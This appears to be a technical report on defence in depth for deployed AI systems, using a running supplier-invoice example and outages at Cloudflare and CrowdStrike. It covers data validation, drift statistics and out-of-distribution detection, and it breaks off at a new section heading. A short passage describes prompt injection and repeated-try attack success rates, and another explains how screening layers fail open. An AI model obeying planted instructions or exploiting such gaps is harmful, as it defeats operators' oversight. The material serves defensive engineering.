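# Layered oversight of deployed AI systems under bad data, unusual inputs and attack

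## What oversight layers do and what they must withstand

An oversight layer is a check around an AI model. It observes something, decides whether it is acceptable, and acts on the decision. Examples include a filter that refuses requests for bomb-making instructions, a rule that rejects an invoice without a date, and an accountant who has to approve a payment before the bank receives it. Organisations that run AI systems usually use several layers, a practice engineers call defence in depth, because nobody can yet build a model that behaves well every time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, concludes that developers still cannot fully stop general-purpose AI systems from doing even well-known and openly harmful things.

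Oversight layers have to stop harmful results while letting legitimate work through. A filter that blocked every request would stop all the harm but leave the organisation without a service, so any claim about how well a layer works needs separate figures for the harm it stops and the legitimate work it lets through.

### From data to effect

An imaginary company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an AI system to read them and propose payments. Like most deployed AI systems, this one forms a pipeline in which a data source feeds a model, the model produces an output, the output leads to an action, and the action affects the world. A check can be placed at any of these points.

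| Stage | In the invoice system | A check that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Suppliers' e-mails and electronic invoice files | Is every required field present, and is the amount a plausible number? |
| Model | A model that extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account | Does this invoice resemble the ones in the training data? |
| Output | A proposed payment | Does the amount match the purchase order? |
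| Action | A payment order to the bank | Has someone with authority approved it? |
| Effect | Money arrives in an account | Does the supplier confirm receipt? |

Bengio and colleagues list further places for oversight in services built on language models: the hardware, users' interactions with the service, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought (the text it generates as it works towards an answer).

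A check near the data source can stop a problem with little effort, but it runs before anyone knows how the model will interpret the data. A check on the payment order can examine the whole proposed payment but has much less time. A check after the transfer can only reveal the loss and start the attempt to recover it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), argues that controls at the moment of action cannot fully neutralise corrupted data that entered at the start, and that good input checks do not remove the need for controls on action. If someone has put a wrong account number into the company's supplier register, every later check that relies on the register will find that the payment matches.

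### The parts of a layer

A layer has an observation, a decision rule and a response. In a check for duplicate invoices, the observation is the supplier's name and the invoice number. The rule is that the same pair must not appear among the invoices already paid. If it does, the response is to hold the payment and send it to a clerk.

An oversight layer can fail in what it observes, the rule it applies or how it responds, so it helps to consider these separately. If the layer doesn't observe the bank account, improving its rule won't help it catch a forged account. The response gets less attention than it should, perhaps because detection is the more interesting technical problem. Bengio and colleagues list several responses, including logging, filtering or modifying content, flagging abnormal activity, shutting the system down and triggering a failsafe. These differ greatly in what they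 prevent, and logging by itself prevents nothing.

A response must also come in time. An alert sent an hour after a payment has left can help investigators, but it is too late to stop the payment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which surveys safeguards for AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, requires that an alarm bring in something that has the authority to intervene and can do so within the time available. Similarly, fences and sensors at a nuclear site detect and delay intruders, but *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that detection and delay both need an accompanying response.

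### Invalid data, unfamiliar inputs and adversaries

Data are invalid when they do not match the format, range or meaning that the system expects. Suppose a supplier changes its billing software and begins to send amounts in cents, but the company's system expects euros. An invoice for €1,250 arrives as 125000. The number is in a valid format, but the AI system reads it as euros and proposes a payment of €125,000.

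On 18 November 2025, an invalid data file caused much of the traffic through Cloudflare's network to fail for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a machine-learning model to score each request to its customers' websites for the likelihood that a bot sent it. The model takes in a file of "features", the traits on which it bases the score. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, and the file, which normally held about 60 features, grew past the software's limit of 200, causing the software that read it to fail.

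The engineers at first suspected an attack, though there was none, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and whether the file came out good or bad depended on which part of the database ran the query. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. Bad data, unusual inputs and attacks can look alike to operators, and mistaking one for another delays the fix because they need different remedies. In this case, the engineers needed to restore an old copy of the file.

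An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is well formed but unlike the model's training data. For example, a new supplier's invoice might show the total at the top of the page and an outstanding balance from last year at the bottom right, where most suppliers put the total. The invoice contains no error, but the model may still extract the wrong number. That number will have the right format and may lie in a plausible range, so a check for invalid data will pass it. Language models have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

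An adversary is a person or group that chooses inputs to make the system fail, and adapts to its defences. In the invoice system, a fraudster poses as a real supplier and announces new bank details in a message made to look genuine.

Attacks differ from bad data and unusual inputs because attackers adapt to the company's checks. Wrong units and strange layouts turn up at rates that don't depend on those checks. If a check caught 99 per cent of unit errors last year, it will probably catch about the same share this year unless the suppliers change, so the company can plan on that figure. But an attacker who finds out what the missed one per cent have in common can send only inputs like those, and last year's figure then predicts very little. Similarly, if the company telephones suppliers only about large payments, fraud will move to small ones.

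Adversaries also benefit from being able to try repeatedly. In prompt injection, an adversary plants an instruction in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows it as if its user had given it. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches one half when p is about 0.067. A safeguard that stops 93 per cent of single attempts would therefore let at least one of ten through about half the time. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their tries are not independent, and later ones should succeed more often than the formula suggests.

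Developers also adapt, training models against known attacks while adversaries look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse. The success rate of attacks in those tests had been falling, but one crowd-sourcing project still gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A layer can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that the layer lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a legitimate case that the layer flags or blocks.

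Many layers compute a score for each case and flag everything above a threshold. Suppose that 20 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices should be stopped, and that a layer scores each invoice for suspicion. With a high threshold, it flags 12 of the 20 and 50 legitimate invoices. With a low threshold, it flags 18 of the 20 and 600 legitimate invoices. Lowering the threshold cuts the misses from eight to two but multiplies the false alarms by twelve. If clerks spend six minutes on each flagged invoice, their work rises from about six hours a month to about 62, and the share of flagged invoices that are bad falls from about one in five to about one in 34.

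These numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears wherever harmful cases are rare. To tell good invoices from bad more reliably, the company needs a better observation or a better rule, not a different threshold. Either improvement can reduce both kinds of error together. Where the threshold belongs depends on how much harm each error does. A lost €125,000 would pay for many hours of checking, while a public chatbot whose filter wrongly refuses one customer in sixteen will soon lose most of its customers.

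Vendors commonly leave this choice to the buyer. Google Cloud's guide *Securing your AI advantage* advertises adjustable thresholds for categories of harmful content in its product Model Armor, which screens the text going into and out of language models. Two companies can run the same product with quite different rates of misses and false alarms, so a single published accuracy figure will not describe both.

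### When the layer itself breaks

Layers are software, or people who depend on software, so they sometimes stop working. The operator can then fail closed, which means stopping the service; fail open, which means continuing without the broken component; or fail stale, which means continuing with its last good version. If the invoice system can't reach the supplier register, failing closed means no payments go out. Failing open means payments go out without anyone comparing the account numbers. Failing stale means comparing them with yesterday's copy of the register, which will be correct for all but the few suppliers whose details changed this morning.

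Cloudflare's outage produced two of these outcomes at once, apparently without anyone having chosen either. Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its traffic software. The new version returned errors, so in effect it failed closed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false alarms. Customers whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

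According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of the repairs, the company's systems now fail stale where they can. Where they cannot, engineers have decided case by case whether a system should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot filter would now reject an unreadable file and keep using the old one, or fail open if it had none.

That order makes sense for a company whose customers pay to stay online. A payments department would probably choose differently, since few invoices are due within the hour and money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. The risk of attack strengthens the case for caution, because when a layer fails open, attackers have a reason to break it as well as deceive it.

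Buyers do not always choose whether a layer fails open or closed. According to Google Cloud's product documentation page *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and processes the request anyway if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. But the request fails if the customer's screening template does not exist in the region that handles it. A customer who had tested only this configuration mistake, where the layer fails closed, could easily assume that it also fails closed in an outage.

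### From reactors to language models

Defence in depth entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud's *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017). At first it meant putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) explains that barriers alone did not give enough assurance because they needed protection themselves. Engineers therefore added levels of defence: cautious design, then systems to control abnormal operation, then safety equipment to contain accidents. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 drew attention to managing severe accidents and to emergency response outside the plant, which became the fourth and fifth levels. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five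 levels.

Two conditions in the 1996 document are directly relevant to AI systems. First, the levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. Fire, flood and earthquake get special attention because they can damage several levels together. Second, having other levels does not justify running the plant with one missing. An operator that lets requests through unscreened when a screening layer fails is doing roughly what the second condition forbids.

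Around 1990, the psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known image, the Swiss cheese model. Each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* distinguishes two sorts of hole in Reason's scheme. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers, such as a clerk approving a payment unread. Latent failures are poor management decisions or flawed designs, such as a rule that lets the same clerk edit the supplier register. Hospitals, aviation and process safety all adopted the model. In process safety, which deals with fires and leaks at chemical plants and oil rigs, each slice usually stands for a particular safety system.

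Reason's Swiss cheese metaphor fits bad data and unusual inputs better than it fits attacks. The holes in it open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That suits the invoice in cents and the unknown layout. It suits the forger of bank details less well, because the forger is looking for the place where the holes line up and may keep looking until it turns up.

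AI developers have adopted the Swiss cheese model all the same. Bengio and colleagues include a diagram of it and describe developers stacking imperfect safeguards: a model with safety training, filters on its inputs and outputs, and further content monitors. The November 2025 update places these in a longer sequence from training through deployment to monitoring after release, with society's capacity to absorb harm as the last layer. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some risk-management practices legal requirements. Layering is attractive partly because, if layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat whether failures are independent as the crucial question.

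Developers know mainly from testing how much protection the stack gives. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that industry has converged on a similar arrangement of input, output and agent-level checks, and that these detect and reduce harm but rarely guarantee its absence.

Some organisations also believe they have several layers when they have only one. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this mistake the "donut". A company trains its model to refuse bad requests, perhaps trains it again to refuse more, and mistakes the result for defence in depth. The extra training may shrink the hole, but the company still has only one layer. Using the same model to guard itself does not solve this, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. *Towards Safe World Models* calls for layers with partly separate observations,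 models and authority. For the forged bank details, that means checking the new account against a source other than the message that announced it.

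## Checking data before the model uses it

An invoice that wrongly lists amounts in cents is easiest to stop before the model reads it. Most checks at this stage are rule layers, which use fixed rules and no learned model. A computer can apply hundreds of these rules to an invoice in under a second. The checks usually run in order from simple to demanding. Early checks test the form and size of each field, later ones test whether the fields agree with each other, and the last ones test whether a whole batch resembles earlier batches.

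### Fields, ranges and totals

A schema lists the fields a record must contain and the type of each, such as text, date or number. Peppol, a standard for electronic invoices, requires every invoice line to have a quantity, a unit of measure, a net amount, an item name and a price. Currency codes must come from a standard list, and amounts may have at most two decimal places. In the invoice system, rules like these stop an invoice without a date, or one with "see attached" in the amount field. They don't stop an amount of 125000 that is in cents instead of euros, because it is a valid number and the currency code is EUR in both cases.

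A scanned invoice has no fields until the model extracts them, so the company has to run the same checks on the model's output.

Range checks set limits on a value. Peppol forbids negative prices, but a useful upper limit has to come from the company's own records. If a supplier's past invoices ran from €800 to €2,000, a limit of €10,000 for that supplier will stop the €125,000 payment. A single limit for all suppliers would work less well, because a company that sometimes buys machines for €200,000 would have to set it above that, and the invoice in cents would get through. The supplier's own limit still misses a €15 delivery charge that arrives as 1500, and it holds up the supplier's first genuine large order.

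Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar mistake with units in February 2026. An employee processing rewards for a promotion entered bitcoin instead of won, and the exchange credited about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026). The intended sum was 620,000 won, or about $426. Users sold 1,786 of the bitcoins within minutes, before the exchange froze their accounts. Bithumb held only 42,000 bitcoins, and its policy was to compare each transfer with its actual holdings. *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion Error* (Kim, 2026) reports that this check failed. The chief executive largely blamed a lag of about 24 hours in updating the recorded balance. A range check that takes its limit from a recorded balance is unreliable when that balance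 is out of date.

Consistency checks compare fields with each other. For example, Peppol's rule *BR-CO-15* requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT. Suppose the €1,250 invoice consists of €1,000 for goods and €250 for VAT. If the supplier's new software put only the final total in cents, the invoice would fail this check, because 1,000 plus 250 is not 125,000. But if the software put every amount in cents, the invoice would pass, because 100,000 plus 25,000 is 125,000. Multiplying all the amounts by 100 keeps every such sum correct. The company can still catch the error by comparing the invoice with the purchase order, because the order comes from its own records.

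Sometimes the data needed for a consistency check are missing. An invoice may state its VAT in a second currency, but the file contains no exchange rate, so Peppol's rules do not test the conversion. Peppol's example of such an invoice gives the VAT as €1,000.00 and as 100,017.50 Swedish kronor. This implies a rate of about 100 kronor to the euro, but the actual rate in recent years has been about 11.

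*A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a basic set of rules caught only seven of 16 errors planted in a data pipeline. Further tests, some written by a language model, brought the total to 16. The most useful of these checked the meaning of categories and whether data were complete further down the pipeline. However, the researchers evaluated the tests on the same errors they had used to generate them, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how many new errors the tests would catch.

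### Statistics over a batch

Some errors only become visible across many records. A €15 charge that arrives as 1500 looks ordinary until a thousand like it appear in a month. The simplest batch checks are counts. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025), which describes data checks for regulated organisations, includes rules on the number of rows in a table and on empty fields.

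The limits need to suit the data. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), which describes pipelines that AI agents build and run, sets a warning for when a batch loses 30 per cent of its rows and treats a loss of 90 per cent as critical, but sets the warning for growth at 500 per cent. That may be reasonable for a step that often expands its data, but a file that normally stays the same size could double without triggering a warning.

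Other checks compare the distribution of values with an earlier one. The population stability index (PSI) is the measure that banks use most widely to see whether current borrowers resemble those on whose records they built a credit model. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the values into bins and works out each bin's expected and actual share of the total:

PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

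No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more.

Suppose that half the company's invoices are normally for less than €500, 30 per cent for €500 to €5,000, and 20 per cent for more. A billing firm that handles a fifth of the invoices, all for between €60 and €490, switches its software from euros to cents. Those invoices now appear to be for €6,000 to €49,000, so they move from the lowest bin to the highest.

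| Invoice amount | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €500 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| €500 to €5,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over €5,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.241** |

People usually interpret the result using a rule of thumb that *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces to a 1994 work by Lewis. A value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs investigation, and a higher value signals a material change that may require a new model. By this rule, the company should investigate its 0.24. But *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change, which would put the same 0.24 in the most serious category.

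Neither rule accounts for the number of records. Potgieter and colleagues simulated batches to see how often the index reached 0.25. With 50 records in ten equal bins and no real change, it did so in about 24 per cent of batches, so a bank that followed the rule would often rebuild a model unnecessarily. With 500 records and a moderate real change, it did so in only about 0.03 per cent. The second result is weaker evidence against the rule, because the real change had an index of 0.1 and a larger sample brings the estimate closer to that value, which made it unlikely to reach 0.25. Failing to flag the change is a mistake only if a change of that size harms the model.

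The company can calculate how likely a PSI at least as high as its 0.24 would be if nothing had changed. In that case, the number of records times the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. For three bins, the probability is about e^(−0.12n), where n is the number of records. That is about one in eleven for a batch of 20 invoices, though the approximation is rough for so few, and practically zero for a month's 10,000 invoices.

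Statistical significance can also be the wrong standard for large batches, because almost any change in them will meet it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5. A standard test finds this change significant, although few practitioners would care about half a percentage point. Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding beforehand how large a shift the organisation can tolerate in any one bin, say five percentage points, and raising the alarm only when the data indicate a larger shift. This requires more of the organisation than a rule of thumb does, but the limit is then at least related to the harm a shift could do.

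The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin that used to be empty fills up, or the reverse. A more serious problem, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, is that the index doesn't show whether the world or the measurement changed. Buying more expensive equipment could have given the company the same 0.24 as the switch to cents. Somebody has to check a few of the invoices to find out which happened.

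### What to do with data that fail

The company can reject bad data, quarantine it, repair it, or keep using the last good version. Rejecting an invoice means sending it back to the supplier, who is best placed to correct it. Peppol includes the severity of a failure in each rule, marking most rules "fatal" and a few "warning". Rejection works well for a missing date but badly for an amount that is merely unusual, because a legitimate supplier may then wait weeks for payment.

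Quarantining an invoice means setting it aside for a person to examine while the others go through. This suits doubtful cases, provided someone reviews the queued invoices. For the 0.24, the company could quarantine all the invoices from the billing firm and pay everyone else. Quarantining only the invoices that look too large would miss the small ones, which would also be wrong.

Engineers sometimes stop the whole pipeline instead. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), an interview study of people who put machine-learning prototypes into operation, distinguishes checks that flag a problem for review from "fail-safe" checks that let nothing proceed until someone has resolved it. The interviewees used fail-safe checks where bad data could compromise business decisions. It would make sense to stop everything if the supplier register arrived empty, but not for a problem with one invoice.

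Automatic repair is quick but can be dangerous. Removing a stray space from an invoice number is safe because the intended number is clear. A rule that divides suspiciously large amounts by 100 would correct the invoice in cents, but it would also reduce a correct €125,000 bill for a machine to €1,250. Repairs can also hide the fault that made them necessary, so the company should keep the original data and count how often each repair runs.

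Keeping the last good version, called failing stale, only makes sense for data that stay useful for a while, such as the supplier register. Last month's invoice can't replace this month's. The software must check a new file before it overwrites the old one, and someone must decide how old a copy may get before the system stops using it.

### Releasing new data in stages

A file can pass all these checks and still break the software that reads it. Staged rollout limits the damage. The operator first sends the new version of the file to a small part of the system and monitors measures such as crashes, delays and the share of cases the checks flag. If these stay normal for a set time, the operator sends the new version to a larger part, and so on until the whole system has it. If they worsen, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

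CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a staged rollout process that the security company adopted after one of its updates crashed customers' computers. An update goes first to a small test group and then to successively wider "rings" of machines. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on the update's effects.

Live trials reveal faults that tests with synthetic data miss. The engineers interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* said that synthetic data could not reproduce the scale and distribution of real data, and they saw no substitute for checking a model in operation. But a small first stage may contain too few cases to reveal a rare fault. If the company sends one per cent of its invoices, or 100 a month, through a new version, a fault that affects one invoice in 200 has only about a 39 per cent chance of appearing in a month. The operator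 must also be monitoring something that the fault visibly affects. A crash is visible within minutes, but a wrong payment may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

Operators also have to release data in stages, not just code. In June 2025, many Google Cloud services failed worldwide although Google had released the faulty code region by region. According to Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the new code lacked proper error handling but would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. Two weeks after the rollout began, someone inserted a policy that contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region.

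### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare sent each new version of its bot-detection file to every machine on its network at once, without a staged rollout, because the people who run bots change their tactics quickly. As a result, a bad file reached every machine within minutes.

The trouble began with a well-meant change to database permissions, which let users see the details of tables to which they already had indirect access. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without naming the database. Until that morning it had found the columns in one database. Now it found them in a second one as well, which produced the duplicate rows that took the file over its limit of 200 features. Cloudflare gives the times in UTC:

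| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Now confident that the feature file is the trigger, engineers concentrate on restoring an old copy |
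| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The limit of 200 was itself a check. The software set aside memory for the features in advance, so it compared their number with the limit and correctly found that the file had too many. But it lacked a sensible response. In the newer version of the proxy (the software that passes requests on to customers' websites), the programmers had used a command that stops the program when an error occurs, so the program stopped and visitors saw error pages.

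The older version caused false alarms because it gave a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. If the proxy had sent a separate value for "no score", those rules could have distinguished a broken model from a suspicious visitor.

Finding the cause took much longer than distributing the fix, partly because the engineers mistakenly suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic. About two hours passed between the first manual investigation and the decision to focus on the file. Once the engineers had tested an old copy, the main recovery took six minutes.

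Other parts of Cloudflare's system made the outage worse. Its debugging software used so much computing power adding detail to error reports that it slowed the network. Most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was also down. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel until about 15:30. The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service. Some organisations may have improvised ways to bypass Cloudflare, and Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for them to ask afterwards, including who approved the emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

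Another outage followed on 5 December 2025, and on 1 May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had completed repairs for both. It traced both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. The bot-detection software now keeps using its old file if a new one is invalid, or lets traffic through if it has no old file. Cloudflare also built a tool called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes, including data files like this one, in stages and reverses them automatically if the network's health worsens. For one of its main services, Cloudflare also divides customers into groups that run on separate copies of the software. Changes go to non-paying customers first and the most critical groups last.

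Cloudflare also prepared for future failures by building backup access to 18 key services, in case its own security products were down when staff needed them. More than 200 people practised using this access in a drill on 7 April 2026. The company also wrote mandatory rules for programmers. One rule bans the command that had stopped the proxy, except in tests and build scripts. AI systems check all new code against the rules and flag possible violations for a person to examine.

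Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. That is the company's own prediction, and the drill tested emergency access rather than the handling of a bad file. The repairs also took months, and on 20 February 2026, before they were finished, another outage hit the system that holds customers' internet addresses. Any change to the address data still took effect across the whole network immediately (Cloudflare, 2026). By May, most but not all configuration changes went out gradually.

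### Valid data that are false

Validation tests whether data look right, so it can miss false data that look normal. If a supplier delivers ten boxes and bills for twelve, every field will have the correct type, the amount will be ordinary and the VAT will add up. Only the delivery note or the storekeeper can show that two boxes are missing. Forged bank details can also pass validation, because the account number itself can be valid.

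Checks on distributions have a related weakness. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, explains that these checks treat some earlier data as the desired state. If a supplier had always billed in cents and nobody had noticed, the expected distribution would include those invoices, and the check would raise an alarm when the supplier corrected the mistake.

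A validator can also be built on the same wrong assumption as the software it protects. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was a file of rules for detecting attacks, separate from the company's AI models, and it had passed CrowdStrike's validator for such files.

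The validator worked from a definition that listed 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because earlier files, and all 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches any value, so the software never had to read that field. The July file contained a specific criterion for field 21, and the validator accepted it because the definition included that field. The software then tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty, and Windows crashed.

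The file would also have passed any further checks against the same definition. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check to the software itself to stop it from reading past the end of the list. It also changed its test procedures so that every new file is tested before release, even when an earlier file of the same type has passed.

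## Recognising inputs the model was not built for

A correct invoice in an unfamiliar layout passes checks for invalid data, so the company also needs a check that estimates whether the model can handle a given input. Most such checks compute a score from the model's own output or internal state, so they need little extra computation but depend on the model when it is least reliable.

### A new mix and a new kind

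Suppose that 5 per cent of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices are handwritten. The model misreads 23 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the printed ones, so it makes 400 errors a month (115 plus 285). Then the company takes on a group of small builders, and the handwritten share rises to 30 per cent. The model reads each kind as accurately as before but now makes 900 errors a month. No single invoice is unusual, so only statistics over a whole batch can show the change.

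A changed mix can also make the model's confidence wrong. If 95 per cent of the suppliers in the training data wrote the day before the month, the model may read "03/04/2026" as 3 April with 95 per cent confidence. Once half the invoices with such dates come from American suppliers, who write the month first, the model will still report 95 per cent but be right only half the time.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the input looks different but a correct answer still exists, from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model has never seen. An invoice in a new layout is an example of covariate shift, and the company wants the model to read it correctly. If a payment reminder lands in the invoice inbox, that is semantic shift, and the company wants the model to reject it because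 there is no correct payment to propose.

A model can be confidently wrong about inputs it was not built for. Training pushes a classifier to learn the features that separate its training classes, but not any others. The classifier must also divide 100 per cent of its confidence among those classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that can tell trucks from cars. If a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks, the model may confidently label it a truck.

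### Three ways to score an input

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The simplest detection score is the maximum class probability, which is the largest of these p_k. A low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

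Energy = −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Two inputs can have the same maximum class probability but different energies. Suppose a model sorts documents into invoices, credit notes and reminders, and gives one document logits of 10, 2 and 1. Its maximum class probability is 0.9995 and its energy is about −10. A second document has logits of 4, −4 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the maximum class probability is again 0.9995, but the energy is higher, at about −4, because the model found much weaker evidence for every class.

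A third score measures how far the input lies from the training examples. Just before its last layer, the network represents the input as a list of numbers, its internal features, written h. The Mahalanobis distance compares h with the average features μ_c of each training class c:

Distance = smallest value over all classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its inverse makes a deviation count for more in a feature that varies little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance when that feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10.

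Researchers have proposed dozens of refinements, but Li and colleagues note that simple scores such as the maximum class probability still tend to match the best results on recent benchmarks.

### Results on benchmarks

Researchers test a detector by mixing familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and checking how well its score separates them. One of the two figures they usually report is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector will score a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 100 per cent for perfect separation and 50 per cent for guessing.

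The other figure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold lets 95 per cent of familiar ones pass. It is therefore the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. In practice, that rate produces many false alarms when most inputs are familiar. If 50 of the company's 10,000 invoices were unfamiliar and FPR95 were 60 per cent, the detector would stop 20 of the 50 along with about 500 ordinary invoices.

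Results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. The table shows results for a detector from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) that uses a model trained on both images and text. The familiar images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, or from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

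| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | How different | AUROC (%) | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, hand-picked difficult photographs | Nearly similar | 84.16 | 60.90 |
| ImageNet | Textures, such as stripes | Obviously different | 96.74 | 18.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Nearly similar | 84.19 | 60.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Obviously different | 99.97 | 0.01 |
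| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Nearly similar | 91.81 | 37.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Obviously different | 100.00 | 0.00 |

The detector almost never confuses a photograph with a handwritten digit, but in two of the three tests it accepts most of the unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. A detector with an AUROC of 84 can still have a miss rate of 60 per cent. The invoice system's unfamiliar inputs would mostly resemble familiar ones, since a supplier's reminder looks a lot like its invoice.

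Some of this gap comes from how the tests are designed. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard ImageNet benchmark sorts unfamiliar datasets into "near" and "far" by how hard they are to detect, so detectors are bound to score worse on the near ones. For CIFAR, the datasets are sorted by similarity of content and appearance instead, and the gap still appears.

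Other methods do no better on average, and some do much worse. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with scores based on logits, including maximum class probability and energy, and found an average FPR95 of over 60 per cent. *BootOOD* (2025) reports a distance-based score with an AUROC of 46.7 on images similar to those in CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing, and 66.5 on obviously different ones. Progress is also slow. In a comparison of 34 methods, *RankOOD* (2025) had the best AUROC on images similar to those in one dataset, but its lead over the strongest earlier method was only 0.50 per cent.

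A company can't rely on rankings alone to choose a detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that rankings of detectors that need no training for the task do not carry over from one context to another. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that methods tended to specialise. One excelled at detecting images obviously different from the training data but was poor at detecting those only slightly different, while the energy score showed the opposite pattern. Most methods were also developed on everyday photographs. When *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compared methods across other fields, the researchers had to search for suitable settings for each benchmark. They sometimes did this using samples of unfamiliar inputs supplied with the benchmark, which a company deploying a detector may not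 have.

### Whether such detection can be learned

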